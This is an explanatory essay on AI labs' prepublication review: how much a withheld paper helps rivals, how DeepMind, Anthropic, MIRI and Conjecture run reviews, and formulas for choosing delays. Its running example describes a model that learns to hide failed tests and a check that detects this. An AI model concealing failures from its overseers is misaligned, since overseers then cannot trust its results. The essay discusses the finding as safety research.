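Reasoning models may be a case in which seeing that a method worked was not enough for a rival to catch up quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and anyone could see that it worked. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written under a pseudonym, compares each lab's progress on an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests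 that both changes came from the same kind of training, which reached Anthropic later. Other people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code. If nostalgebraist is right, a strong lab took about a year to get the full benefit of a method it knew existed, and a detailed paper could have saved it months.

Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about this kind of training at first, but wrongly assumed that the other companies knew about it. A reviewer who makes the same mistake would conclude that a paper would barely help rivals when it would help them a lot.

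### What secret methods seem to be worth now

A more recent study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), compared 809 models from different companies, released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used an estimate of the computation used to train each model and the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. It then estimated how much of each score came from computation, from advances shared across the field, from the developer's own advantages, and from factors specific to that model.

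For the highest-scoring models, computation explained 80–90% of performance. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, with shared and proprietary advances contributing about equally. Some developers also used computation far more efficiently than others, and one was estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer. This suggests that a secret method alone rarely takes a follower to the frontier, but may be a big help in building a cheap model that does what an expensive one did a year earlier.

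The study is less useful for estimating how much any single paper would help a follower. Its measure of a developer's advantage includes good datasets and stronger models to learn from, which a follower can't get by reading papers. The developers had also been reading one another's papers for years, so comparing them doesn't show how they would have done without those papers. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, whose training methods are probably among the most closely guarded.

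A method can also be worth more to a large follower than to a small one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites research that found much past progress depended on scale, meaning the same improvement multiplied the value of a large training run more than that of a small one. A lab that tests a new method only on small models may underestimate how much a large competitor would gain from it.

Shlegeris, who works on AI safety outside the labs, gives one of the few estimates of the value of private information in units of time. He guesses that joining a frontier lab would be about as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise know in two and a half months, and says this is close to the median view of the lab staff he has asked. But he is judging how useful the information is for making AI go well, and he considers new training algorithms the least important part of that information.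 A competitor would value them more. He also doubts that labs have many big algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models aren't far behind despite less computing power. He concedes that the developers of those models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their own methods may lag further than their models do.

### Turning a saving into months

Many papers describe a way to train a model with less compute. A reviewer can express that saving as time by using *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. A follower that adopts a method which halves the compute needed for training can act as if it had twice as many chips. The reviewer then has to estimate how long the follower would have taken to double its effective compute without the paper.

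If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it takes *t* years to grow by a factor *k*, where *gᵗ* = *k*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a follower's effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from better methods and threefold from more computation. A method that halves the compute needed for training has *k* = 2, so it is worth ln 2 / ln 9 = 0.315 years of the follower's progress, or about 3.8 months.

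That is the value to a follower that lacks the method and wouldn't find it for a long time. If the follower would find the method itself in two months, the paper can't save it more than two months, because after that it would have had the same advantage without the paper. The reviewer also has to allow for the chance that the follower already uses the method. Say there is a 30% chance that it does, a 30% chance that it would find the method in two months, and a 40% chance that it wouldn't find it within a year. The expected uplift is then at most

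0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 2.1 months.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Months saved if the follower lacks the method | Expected uplift in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Effective compute grows 15-fold a year | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Effective compute grows threefold a year | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| The method saves 30% of the cost instead of half | 1.9 | 1.4 |
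| 80% chance that the follower already has it, 10% that it would find it in two months | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Even odds that its staff can't make the method work | 3.8 | 1.1 |

In this example, the answer depends most on what the follower already knows, which is also the hardest thing for the lab to check. A reviewer should therefore spend more time finding out what rivals know than refining the growth rate. Recent hires, rumours and hints in rivals' own papers may all help.

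The growth rate of effective compute is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets out three estimates, all of which imply that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result three- to fourfold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine a threefold gain from methods with fivefold growth in computation, which gives the 15-fold rate in the table. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. A follower that can't buy more chips would have to rely on better methods alone, so its effective compute might only triple each year.

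These figures may all understate how fast followers can catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the training computation needed to reach an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. If computation also triples every year, a method that halves the training computation needed saves a follower only 1.6 to 2.1 months. The estimate may be too high, because developers increasingly train for well-known tests and newer models are more likely to have seen the questions. Still, a follower is trying to reach a level that someone else has already reached, so a reviewer should at least try the calculation with a catch-up rate.

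The formula also assumes that the follower is limited by computation. In the earlier example of a method that saves 30%, the follower gained only two weeks, because it already had its chips and used the saving to finish a planned run sooner. In the table, the same saving gains the follower nearly two months, because it uses the saving to train a better model than it otherwise could. Either calculation can be right, so the reviewer has to decide which better describes the follower, and neither does if the follower's main constraint is a lack of experienced staff.

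### When progress speeds up

A gain worth many months of progress in 2024 may be worth only a few weeks now. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the log-perplexity of its base models, which falls as they get better at predicting text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A method that lowered it by 0.02 would have been worth 11 months of progress at the old rate, but is worth about seven weeks at the new one.

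The faster rate may not last. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, part of the jump came from clearing a backlog, and a reviewer who assumes rivals will keep moving at this pace would underestimate how much a paper would help them.

A reviewer also can't use these figures to value a paper on post-training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. For post-training methods, the reviewer could instead ask how long the follower's models have recently taken to make a similar gain on the relevant tasks.

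### Where reviewers go wrong

A paper's novelty is a poor guide to how much it would help a follower, though a lab's reviewers may look for new ideas out of habit, as reviewers for journals and conferences do. GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of an earlier design. In Cottier's account, OpenAI restricted access to the model partly because it assumed that the model would be the hardest thing to recreate and that the paper contained no truly new insight. Some researchers later argued that the paper was the more dangerous release, because it showed how much could be gained from scale.

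Negative results can help followers too. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up one kind of reinforcement learning for AI agents wouldn't be enough for massive gains. A paper reporting this might have saved a rival from spending heavily on the same approach, even though it would have given the rival no method to copy.

Reviewers can also underestimate papers by judging them one at a time. With ninefold annual growth, a method that saves 10% of training costs is worth about two and a half weeks, and a lab might reasonably let it through. Ten such methods, if their savings multiply, cut the cost by 65% and are worth nearly six months. The methods may come from different labs, so no single reviewer sees the total. EleutherAI built its model with GPT-3's published settings, training software from NVIDIA, and a large text collection of its own. It released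 that collection, and Meta then used part of it, along with NVIDIA's software, to train OPT-175B. Rethink Priorities calls this process a "diffusion cascade". A lab could keep a record of what it and others have published on a subject and consider what a follower could do by combining the new paper with that work.

The other common error is to imagine a single typical follower. Cottier thought open code would have saved EleutherAI about four times as long as Meta, and he was 90% confident that openly publishing such code after a delay would speed up the leading labs by a month at most. Because an average of these figures wouldn't describe any of these labs, the reviewer needs a separate estimate for each follower that could affect the outcome, including companies that aren't yet serious competitors. A paper with full code might save the nearest rival a week and a newcomer half a year, and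 the lab would then have to decide which one worries it more.

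## Running an internal review before publication

Labs decide whether, when and in what form to publish research through an internal process called *prepublication review*. This lets them consider an estimate of how much a paper would help followers before the paper comes out. Labs disclose little about how these reviews work, and much of what outsiders know comes from people who were unhappy with them. This may make the reviews look worse than they are, because researchers whose papers passed quickly have little reason to talk to journalists.

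### Google DeepMind's rules

By 2022 DeepMind already had an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, according to Wasil and colleagues. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it much harder to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now had to convince several people that a paper deserved publication. Papers on generative AI could face a six-month embargo if the company considered them "strategic", according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the report. One current researcher thought DeepMind would be unlikely to release something like the transformer paper today.

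The scientists said DeepMind was wary of papers that competitors could exploit or that might make Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Protecting a lead can explain why a lab withholds a training method, but not why it withholds a comparison that its own model loses, since a rival would learn almost nothing from that about building a better model. DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. It also reportedly blocked one that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* attributes decisions like that to a wish not to appear "hostile".

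DeepMind replied that the changes help researchers by telling them early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. It also said it follows a responsible disclosure policy, which gives a company time to fix a security flaw before the details become public. That policy could explain a delay to the ChatGPT paper, but not a permanent block. The number of papers doesn't show whether DeepMind withholds research that would help rivals, because a lab could publish all its work on biology and hold back everything important about Gemini.

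Nicholas Carlini had made a similar complaint under his own name a month earlier. He studies how attackers can exploit machine learning systems, and he left DeepMind after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers, but kept the details private. His case also shows why a lab's list of publications is a poor guide to its review process. To outsiders he seemed to be publishing normally, and they could not see the papers that less stubborn colleagues had given up on.

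Google's internal reviews led to a public dispute in 2020. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru said the company then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that reviewers had received it a day before the deadline, though they needed two weeks. A former colleague replied that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive disclosures, never for their coverage of the literature. That December, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as the classification of people by race or gender. Very little of the dispute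 concerned trade secrets. A company can set up a review to catch leaks and later use it to control how its researchers write about its products.

### What happens when nobody decides

Anthropic has described its procedure only in outline. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder, wrote that the company considers no research area automatically safe to publish. It judges each release separately, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal review for *information hazards*, risks that arise from spreading true information. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish, so outsiders can't check whether the company applies its criteria consistently.

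He was replying to a reader who wondered whether Anthropic should keep more of its interpretability research private. Anthropic publishes this research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, as safety work. But a Stanford group had just credited such research with inspiring Hyena, an architecture meant to handle much longer texts than a transformer with far less computation. A rule that let every interpretability paper through would have given reviewers no chance to consider whether a paper might inspire a new architecture.

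Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his post, had talked to its staff for more than twenty hours. As he understood it, they treat safety as research and publish it, but they don't count training the best models as research and keep that work private. He admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. His description fits Olah's if a paper's subject normally determines whether Anthropic publishes it, and Anthropic uses case-by-case review to identify exceptions. How often Anthropic makes an exception isn't public.

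Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, said he left in October 2024 partly because it was hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable in industry.

Two smaller organisations adopted stricter policies. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made its new research "nondisclosed by default". Results stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a particular safety benefit. Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, published a policy in 2022 that also restricts sharing among its own staff, who learn about a project only if it is relevant to their work. The policy labels information as secret (for named individuals),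 private (for a defined group) or public. In 2023 Wasil and colleagues knew of no other major lab that had disclosed a policy like this.

In practice, the policies differ in who has to make the argument. Suppose the long-project lab's researchers want to publish only their check for hidden test failures. At a lab that normally publishes safety work, a reviewer who wants to stop the paper has to explain what it would give away. Under MIRI's policy, the researchers have to explain who would benefit from it. If nobody argues either way, the first lab will publish the check and MIRI won't.

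Publication rules can't stop employees from taking what they know to their next job. Conjecture's internal restrictions offer some protection against this, but they also leave fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake or notice that two teams are doing the same work. Under either policy, a big lab would also find it harder to recruit academics than would a small group whose members joined knowing they might never publish.

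### A review for the long-project paper

Wasil and colleagues recommend that each lab set up a board to review publications that could contribute to a catastrophe. The board would include at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. Their proposal and the cases above suggest how a workable review might handle the whole long-project paper, including the training method.

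Teams would approach the board while they are still planning a project, as Wasil and colleagues encourage, especially before a large training run. By the time a draft exists, its authors may have spent a year on it and promised it to a conference. At an early meeting, the board could tell the long-project team that its training method will probably stay private, so the team should plan to demonstrate any safety findings on an older model too. DeepMind claims the same benefit for its own rules. The board would need to review the project again later, because nobody knows at the start that the model will learn to hide failed tests.

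Most papers need very little attention. In the proposal, about five volunteers from the safety teams read the abstract, skim the relevant parts and decide whether the paper needs a full review. Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten full reviews a year, partly because OpenAI's website listed just 18 publications for 2022. If a larger lab produced 300 papers a year and its board met every two weeks, the board would have eleven or twelve papers to deal with at each meeting. If the quick reading cleared nine in ten, the board would have about one left to discuss properly.

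For that one, the authors would write down how much they think it would help each important follower and what outsiders would lose if it stayed private. The long-project team might estimate that the pages on training would save the nearest rival five weeks, while the check alone would save it almost nothing. The team might add that three other labs train in a similar way and could start using the check within a month. Wasil and colleagues propose a questionnaire that also asks about racing between labs and alternatives to full disclosure. They warn that researchers may fill it in as a formality or use it to justify a decision already made. A reviewer could guard against this by making their own estimate before reading the authors'.

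#### Who decides

The people who build and sell the product know best what rivals are doing, so the board should hear from them. They shouldn't have a vote, because they gain from keeping useful methods private and withholding embarrassing results. Safety and security staff have less at stake, but they aren't fully independent. Wasil and colleagues worry that a reviewer who knows the lab's leaders are excited about a paper may fear retaliation for opposing it. A reviewer may be just as reluctant to approve a paper the leaders dislike. If the company pays its staff partly in shares, every reviewer on staff also has some financial interest in the company staying ahead of rivals. An outside member would help, and the proposal lets the board involve external people when it needs them.

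A reviewer's place in the company matters too. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that works across its teams and reviews ethics and safety assessments, but the description doesn't mention papers. In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access and independence. Being further from the managers responsible for Gemini could make it easier for the team to disagree with them. But reviewers can't judge research they don't hear about, and people who handle a company's public affairs have reasons to dislike an unflattering paper.

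#### What the board can decide

Wasil and colleagues give the board three possible recommendations: publish, don't publish, or publish a partial or modified version. Delay and private release are also worth listing as separate options, because otherwise a board worried about one section may block the whole paper.

| Verdict | Effect on the long-project paper | What the board should write down |
|---|---|---|
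| Publish | The full draft comes out | Why it would give followers little help |
| Publish with cuts | The finding and the check come out without the training method | Which details it removed, and whether readers can still use the check |
| Delay | The full draft waits | The date or event that ends the wait |
| Share privately | Safety teams at other labs receive the check | Who receives it and what they may do with it |
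| Withhold | The draft stays in a private archive | When the board will reconsider |

Biologists have tried several of these measures. In 2011 a US government advisory board reviewed a paper on a bird flu virus that scientists had altered to spread through the air between mammals, and recommended removing critical details of the method. Leading researchers paused this kind of work for about a year while officials reviewed the risks and drew up new safety standards, and the journal *Science* eventually published the original article. In 2012 scientists who had found a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first publication, but shared it with colleagues to help them quickly develop an antitoxin.

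The bird flu board could only advise, and some scientists had said they would publish whatever it recommended. Wasil and colleagues let each lab decide whether its board's decisions should be binding. Chief executives will probably want the final say on publishing a valuable method, but they should at least have to give written reasons for overruling the board.

For withheld papers, Wasil and colleagues suggest "responsive release". The researchers who made the finding write it up, add a time stamp and a short statement of why they are holding it back, and put everything in an encrypted archive. If another team publishes something sufficiently similar, the lab releases the paper and the statement. If nobody does so within a set time, the researchers may publish anyway.

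The time stamp lets researchers prove that they had the result first. The seventeenth-century physicist Robert Hooke did this by publishing his law of springs as an anagram, which he could unscramble later. A lab can publish a short code computed from the file. Nobody can work out the paper from the code, but anyone who later receives the paper can check that the two match. The system's proposers admit that the original discoverers would probably have to share citations and press coverage with the team that published first, and that someone has to judge whether two findings are similar enough. The authors, who want their paper published, and the company, which may not, could easily disagree about that.

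#### Deadlines, appeals and reasons

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a time limit, such as two weeks. The lab also has to decide what happens when they miss it. If the paper stays blocked, a reviewer can stop it without ever giving a reason. Releasing it automatically could give rivals a usable recipe just because the reviewers were busy. A better rule would send an overdue paper to a named executive who has to decide within a few days. The long-project lab shouldn't make other developers wait even that long to hear about the hidden test failures. It can warn their safety teams privately as soon as it is confident in the finding, and finish reviewing the paper afterwards.

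Researchers also need a way to appeal a decision, and someone other than the person who made the decision should hear the appeal. Without a formal process, only researchers who can risk a fight with their employer will get their papers out. Carlini acknowledged that being able to leave a good job over such a disagreement was a privilege, and a new employee who depends on the company for a visa would be unlikely to try his approach.

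People who lose an appeal may not be free to talk about it either. Some DeepMind staff in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Google says it doesn't enforce these restrictions against former employees and has changed its terms for new staff. Employees want it to delete the clauses from existing contracts too, because they don't think an executive's assurance is enough. The clauses matter for publication review because former employees are one of the few sources of information about papers a lab has blocked.

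Finally, the board would record its reasons for each decision, listing concern about helping rivals separately from concerns about misuse, legal trouble and bad publicity. A year later, someone could then check whether rivals had found the method on their own, which would help reviewers make better estimates. The lab could also publish yearly totals for each verdict and reason without revealing anything about the papers.

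### Signs that a review is failing

Blocked results that would embarrass the company are the clearest warning sign. One test is whether the board would have made the same decision if the result had been favorable. Suppose a lab blocks a paper in which its model loses to a rival's on a set of tests, saying the tests reveal too much about how it evaluates its models. If it approves a paper using the same tests when its model wins, the stated reason was probably not the real one. Outsiders can rarely apply this test because they don't see the blocked paper, but an auditor with access to the board's records could.

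Another sign is that safety papers wait much longer than they should. A lab can miss this if it measures only the papers it has released. If six out of ten safety papers came out after one month and the other four have been waiting for eight, the average wait for the published papers is only one month. Including the other four raises the average to nearly four months so far. The delay may also be deliberate, since a manager who doesn't want to refuse a paper can keep asking for revisions until its authors move on. It would therefore help to count the authors who withdraw papers during review and ask them why.

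Researchers may also leave. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and ITdaily writes that some people left DeepMind directly because of it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, presents figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where AI researchers and engineers work. In the second quarter of 2023, about twelve people joined DeepMind in research and advanced engineering roles for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 only about two did. DeepMind's share of hires for these roles across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

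That is plausible, but these figures can't show that the rules caused the decline. They cover one quarter in 2023 and another in 2026, and the Financial Times reported the new rules a little over halfway between them, so much of the fall could have come earlier. A ratio of joiners to leavers also drops when a company hires fewer people, even if the number leaving stays the same. Zeki relies on public information about 20,900 people at ten companies, so it may miss some staff, and it can't tell whose papers DeepMind blocked.

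The departures have many other possible explanations. Current and former staff told Nolan about generous offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites reports that researchers couldn't get enough of Google's own AI chips while the company sold them to competitors. Fortune (2026) describes a new Gemini model that missed three release deadlines and a dispute with staff over defence contracts. DeepMind had also moved people from open-ended science to products, and a researcher who disliked that change might well have left even if the company had approved every paper.

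Where people went after leaving DeepMind doesn't clearly suggest that publication rules drove them out either. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, both of which keep most of their capability methods private. In 2025 Anthropic gained 22 people in these roles for each one it lost, so researchers are evidently willing to join a secretive lab. Some may care mainly about publishing safety research, as Carlini did, and think Anthropic will let them.

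If the embargo on generative AI papers were driving people out, the losses should be worst among those who work on generative AI. Zeki found that 19.2% of leavers specialised in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of joiners. If two people joined for each one who left, about 31 of these specialists arrived for every 19 who left, so DeepMind probably ended up with more of them, although Zeki calls the difference a net loss. Their share of the staff may have fallen, but strong demand from other companies could explain that as well as the embargo could. DeepMind could investigate this by comparing people whose papers it delayed or blocked with similar colleagues whose papers went through.

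### Compulsory outside review

In all these cases, the lab makes the final decision about its own research. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation might eventually run review boards for the labs. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, describes a much stronger version in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how governments could enforce an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Such an agreement might ban some AI research and require monitoring of similar work. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, two of which would make review compulsory.

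Under one proposal, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to register their plans for monitored research with an outside authority before starting. This would mainly stop people from doing banned research by accident. It would also make excuses harder, because a team caught doing such research would have either been approved by mistake or avoided registering. Ethics boards already review experiments on people in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials. Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research much faster than either, but accepts that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to.

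The other measure would require researchers to submit their results before publishing them, so that the authority could check for banned work. This also has American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop the publication of patent applications that affect national security. AI researchers would have to change their habits more than weapons designers did, since some of them put their code online as they work.

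A company's own review helps it keep its lead, because it can still use a training method it withholds. Scher's authority would be meant to stop anyone, including the leader, from developing a banned method. Checking papers would help only a little, because a lab that never publishes its capability research would have nothing to submit. Scher therefore combines it with other measures, such as full-time auditors inside companies, automated checks of their code and rewards for whistleblowers. Even these could miss small projects. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide.

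An authority with these powers could also abuse them. Scher warns that governments might use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do harm by applying them badly. A company that blocks an embarrassing paper can't stop a university from publishing the same result, but a government might be able to. Researchers would therefore need a right of appeal to someone outside the authority, and written reasons that a court could examine.

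## Choosing how long to delay

When a review board delays a paper, doubling the delay doesn't double its effect, because followers keep doing their own research in the meantime. Once a follower has found the method itself, holding the paper longer doesn't slow that follower any further.

### What a delay costs a follower

Suppose a lab delays a finished paper by *d* months, and a follower would need another *T* months to find the method without it. The follower goes without the method for *d* or *T* months, whichever is shorter. A nine-month delay holds the follower back nine months if it would have needed a year, but only two months if it would have needed two.

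The lab doesn't know *T*, but it may be able to guess the average, τ. The simplest assumption is that a follower that still lacks the method is as likely to find it in one month as in any other. *T* then has an exponential distribution, and the chance that the follower still lacks the method after *t* months is e^(−t/τ). Adding up this chance over the whole delay gives the average time the follower goes without the method:

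∫₀ᵈ e^(−t/τ) dt = τ(1 − e^(−d/τ)).

The table gives the average cost to the follower in months. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on "strategic" papers corresponds to the middle column.

| Average time to find the method (τ) | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.6 |

Extending the delay from six months to twelve adds almost nothing to a lab's lead over a rival that would need two months on average to find the result independently. It adds nearly three months if the rival would need twelve months on average.

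The lab can also work out when to stop waiting. Each extra month helps only if the follower still lacks the method, and after six months the chance of that is 5% when τ is 2, 22% when it is 4, and 61% when it is 12. Suppose the lab thinks the benefit of keeping the method from the follower for a month is three times the harm a month's delay does to everyone else. It should then publish when the chance that the follower still lacks the method falls to one in three. That takes τ ln 3 months, or 2.2 months when τ is 2, 4.4 when it is 4, and 13.2 when it is 12.

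### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the months a follower goes without the method, but the follower may lose less progress than that. A method worth two months of progress can set a follower back by at most two months, however long the follower goes without it. The follower may also have the method already. If there is a 30% chance of this, the average time a follower goes without the method because of a six-month delay, when τ is 4, falls from 3.1 months to 2.2.

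If the follower needs a month to get a published method working, there is a 22% chance that it would find the method itself during that month, in which case the paper's date makes no difference. That chance alone reduces the 3.1 months to 2.4.

A follower can also get the method by hiring someone who knows it or through a leak. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) combines these routes with the follower's own research by adding their rates. If a follower would need 12 months on average through its own research, 12 through hiring and 6 through leaks, the rates add up to 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/3 a month, so the average wait is three months. A lab that considers only the follower's research would overestimate how much a delay achieves. New staff can also bring things that no paper contains. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) describes researchers moving between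 labs, including Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, and notes that such people bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments.

It is doubtful that followers work at a constant rate when research is speeding up. Cotra and Denain date the start of the recent acceleration to February 2026, based on OpenAI's figures for its base models. If followers sped up too, a lab that had chosen a delay a month earlier, using the pace of previous years, would have greatly overestimated how long they would take. Followers also read the same public papers, so one outside discovery could lead several of them to find the method at once.

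The lab should also allow for its uncertainty about τ. If it thinks τ is equally likely to be 2 or 12 months, a six-month delay sets the follower back 3.3 months on average. Using the midpoint of 7 months in the formula would overstate this as 4.0 months. Six months without any sign of the method at a rival is only weak evidence for the longer estimate if the rival keeps its methods private too.

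### How long GPT-3 and Gopher waited

Cottier estimated two early publication delays in his study of how models like GPT-3 spread. He guessed, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before OpenAI published the paper in May 2020. He allowed about three months for testing the model and writing the paper, which leaves a delay of about four months. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, in December 2020 and described it publicly a year later. By the same reasoning, DeepMind delayed that paper by about nine months.

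OpenAI seems to have delayed its paper partly to avoid speeding up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. An employee told Toby Shevlane, who wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, that the delay was one of the things the company could do about AGI. "But it's months, it doesn't really count," the employee added. Shevlane also heard that the wait was stressful because OpenAI stood to lose a lot if another lab published first.

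The reason for Gopher's delay is less certain. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could be harmful without further alignment work. Cottier guessed that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason. DeepMind released the paper alongside a study of the ethical and social risks of language models (DeepMind 2021), so it may have wanted to finish its safety work first. However, it also released a paper on a more efficient architecture the same day, which would have helped rivals catch up.

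Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, but he didn't estimate by how many months. GPT-3's delay was probably effective for its full four months, since he knew of no comparable model announced until a year after the paper. Gopher's delay probably slowed others less per month. By the time DeepMind published, the GPT-3 paper had been public for eighteen months and other companies had announced similar models, so followers were missing only the details and analysis that DeepMind could add.

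OpenAI also published the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post. Google searches for the model stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for about six weeks, until people with early access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. Publishing quietly may have delayed less attentive followers a little longer, but a rival lab would probably have read the paper straight away.

### Who a delay slows most

A delay sets weaker followers back more than strong ones. A strong rival that needs two months on average to find the result on its own loses 1.9 months from a six-month delay, while a newcomer that needs twelve loses 4.7. A lab that is mainly worried about its nearest rival may be holding the paper back from everyone else for little benefit.

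Commey examines a similar problem for open-weight models that people could use for attack or defence, for example by finding flaws in software. A lab can keep control of the model, give selected defenders early access before a public release, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with very few restrictions. While the lab keeps control, sophisticated attackers and defenders both look for substitutes, and the time each group needs to find one follows an exponential distribution. Attackers might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one. Many defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer options.

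Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives attackers an advantage in access over defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. He measures access by how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. In his illustrative example, attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders need 1.43. A year after the lab decides to withhold the model, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised the chance of access at that point by 50 percentage points for defenders and 39 for attackers.

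This doesn't mean the lab should release the model, because unskilled attackers, who would probably never have found a substitute, gain almost the full capability from a release, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, and keeping control in 18.3%. When he allowed a wider range of assumptions, keeping control was best in 32.3%, so the percentages depend heavily on the ranges he chose.

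The result about access applies to papers too, because it depends only on how soon each group would get something by other means. The conclusions about release are harder to apply to papers. A defender can use downloaded weights if it has the hardware to run them, but few small defenders could afford to use a recipe for a frontier model. Publishing the recipe therefore helps small defenders less than publishing weights would, and it gives unskilled attackers almost no help.

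The other difficulty is that Commey treats attackers and defenders as separate groups, but a rival lab can be both. It could use the training method in the long-project paper to catch up, and the check for hidden test failures to make its own models safer. When the follower and the defender are the same company, the leader can't help one without helping the other, but it can publish the check and withhold the method.

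### What other labs lose while they wait

The delay formula can also estimate how much a delay harms safety. Suppose three other labs train models in ways that can produce hidden test failures, and each would need twelve months on average to discover the problem itself. If the long-project lab holds its whole paper for nine months, each of them trains models for an average of 6.3 months without knowing about the problem, or 19 months across the three labs. Labs with the weakest safety research are harmed most, since they would take longest to find the problem.

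By the time a delayed safety finding appears, developers may have moved on to new models. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, studied 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. For each, she took the newest model tested and looked for a later one from the same developer or product line. Among publications where she could identify a successor, the share that came out after the successor's release rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026. In 2026 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, the median model was 228 days old. A six-month embargo would have raised that to more than 400 days.

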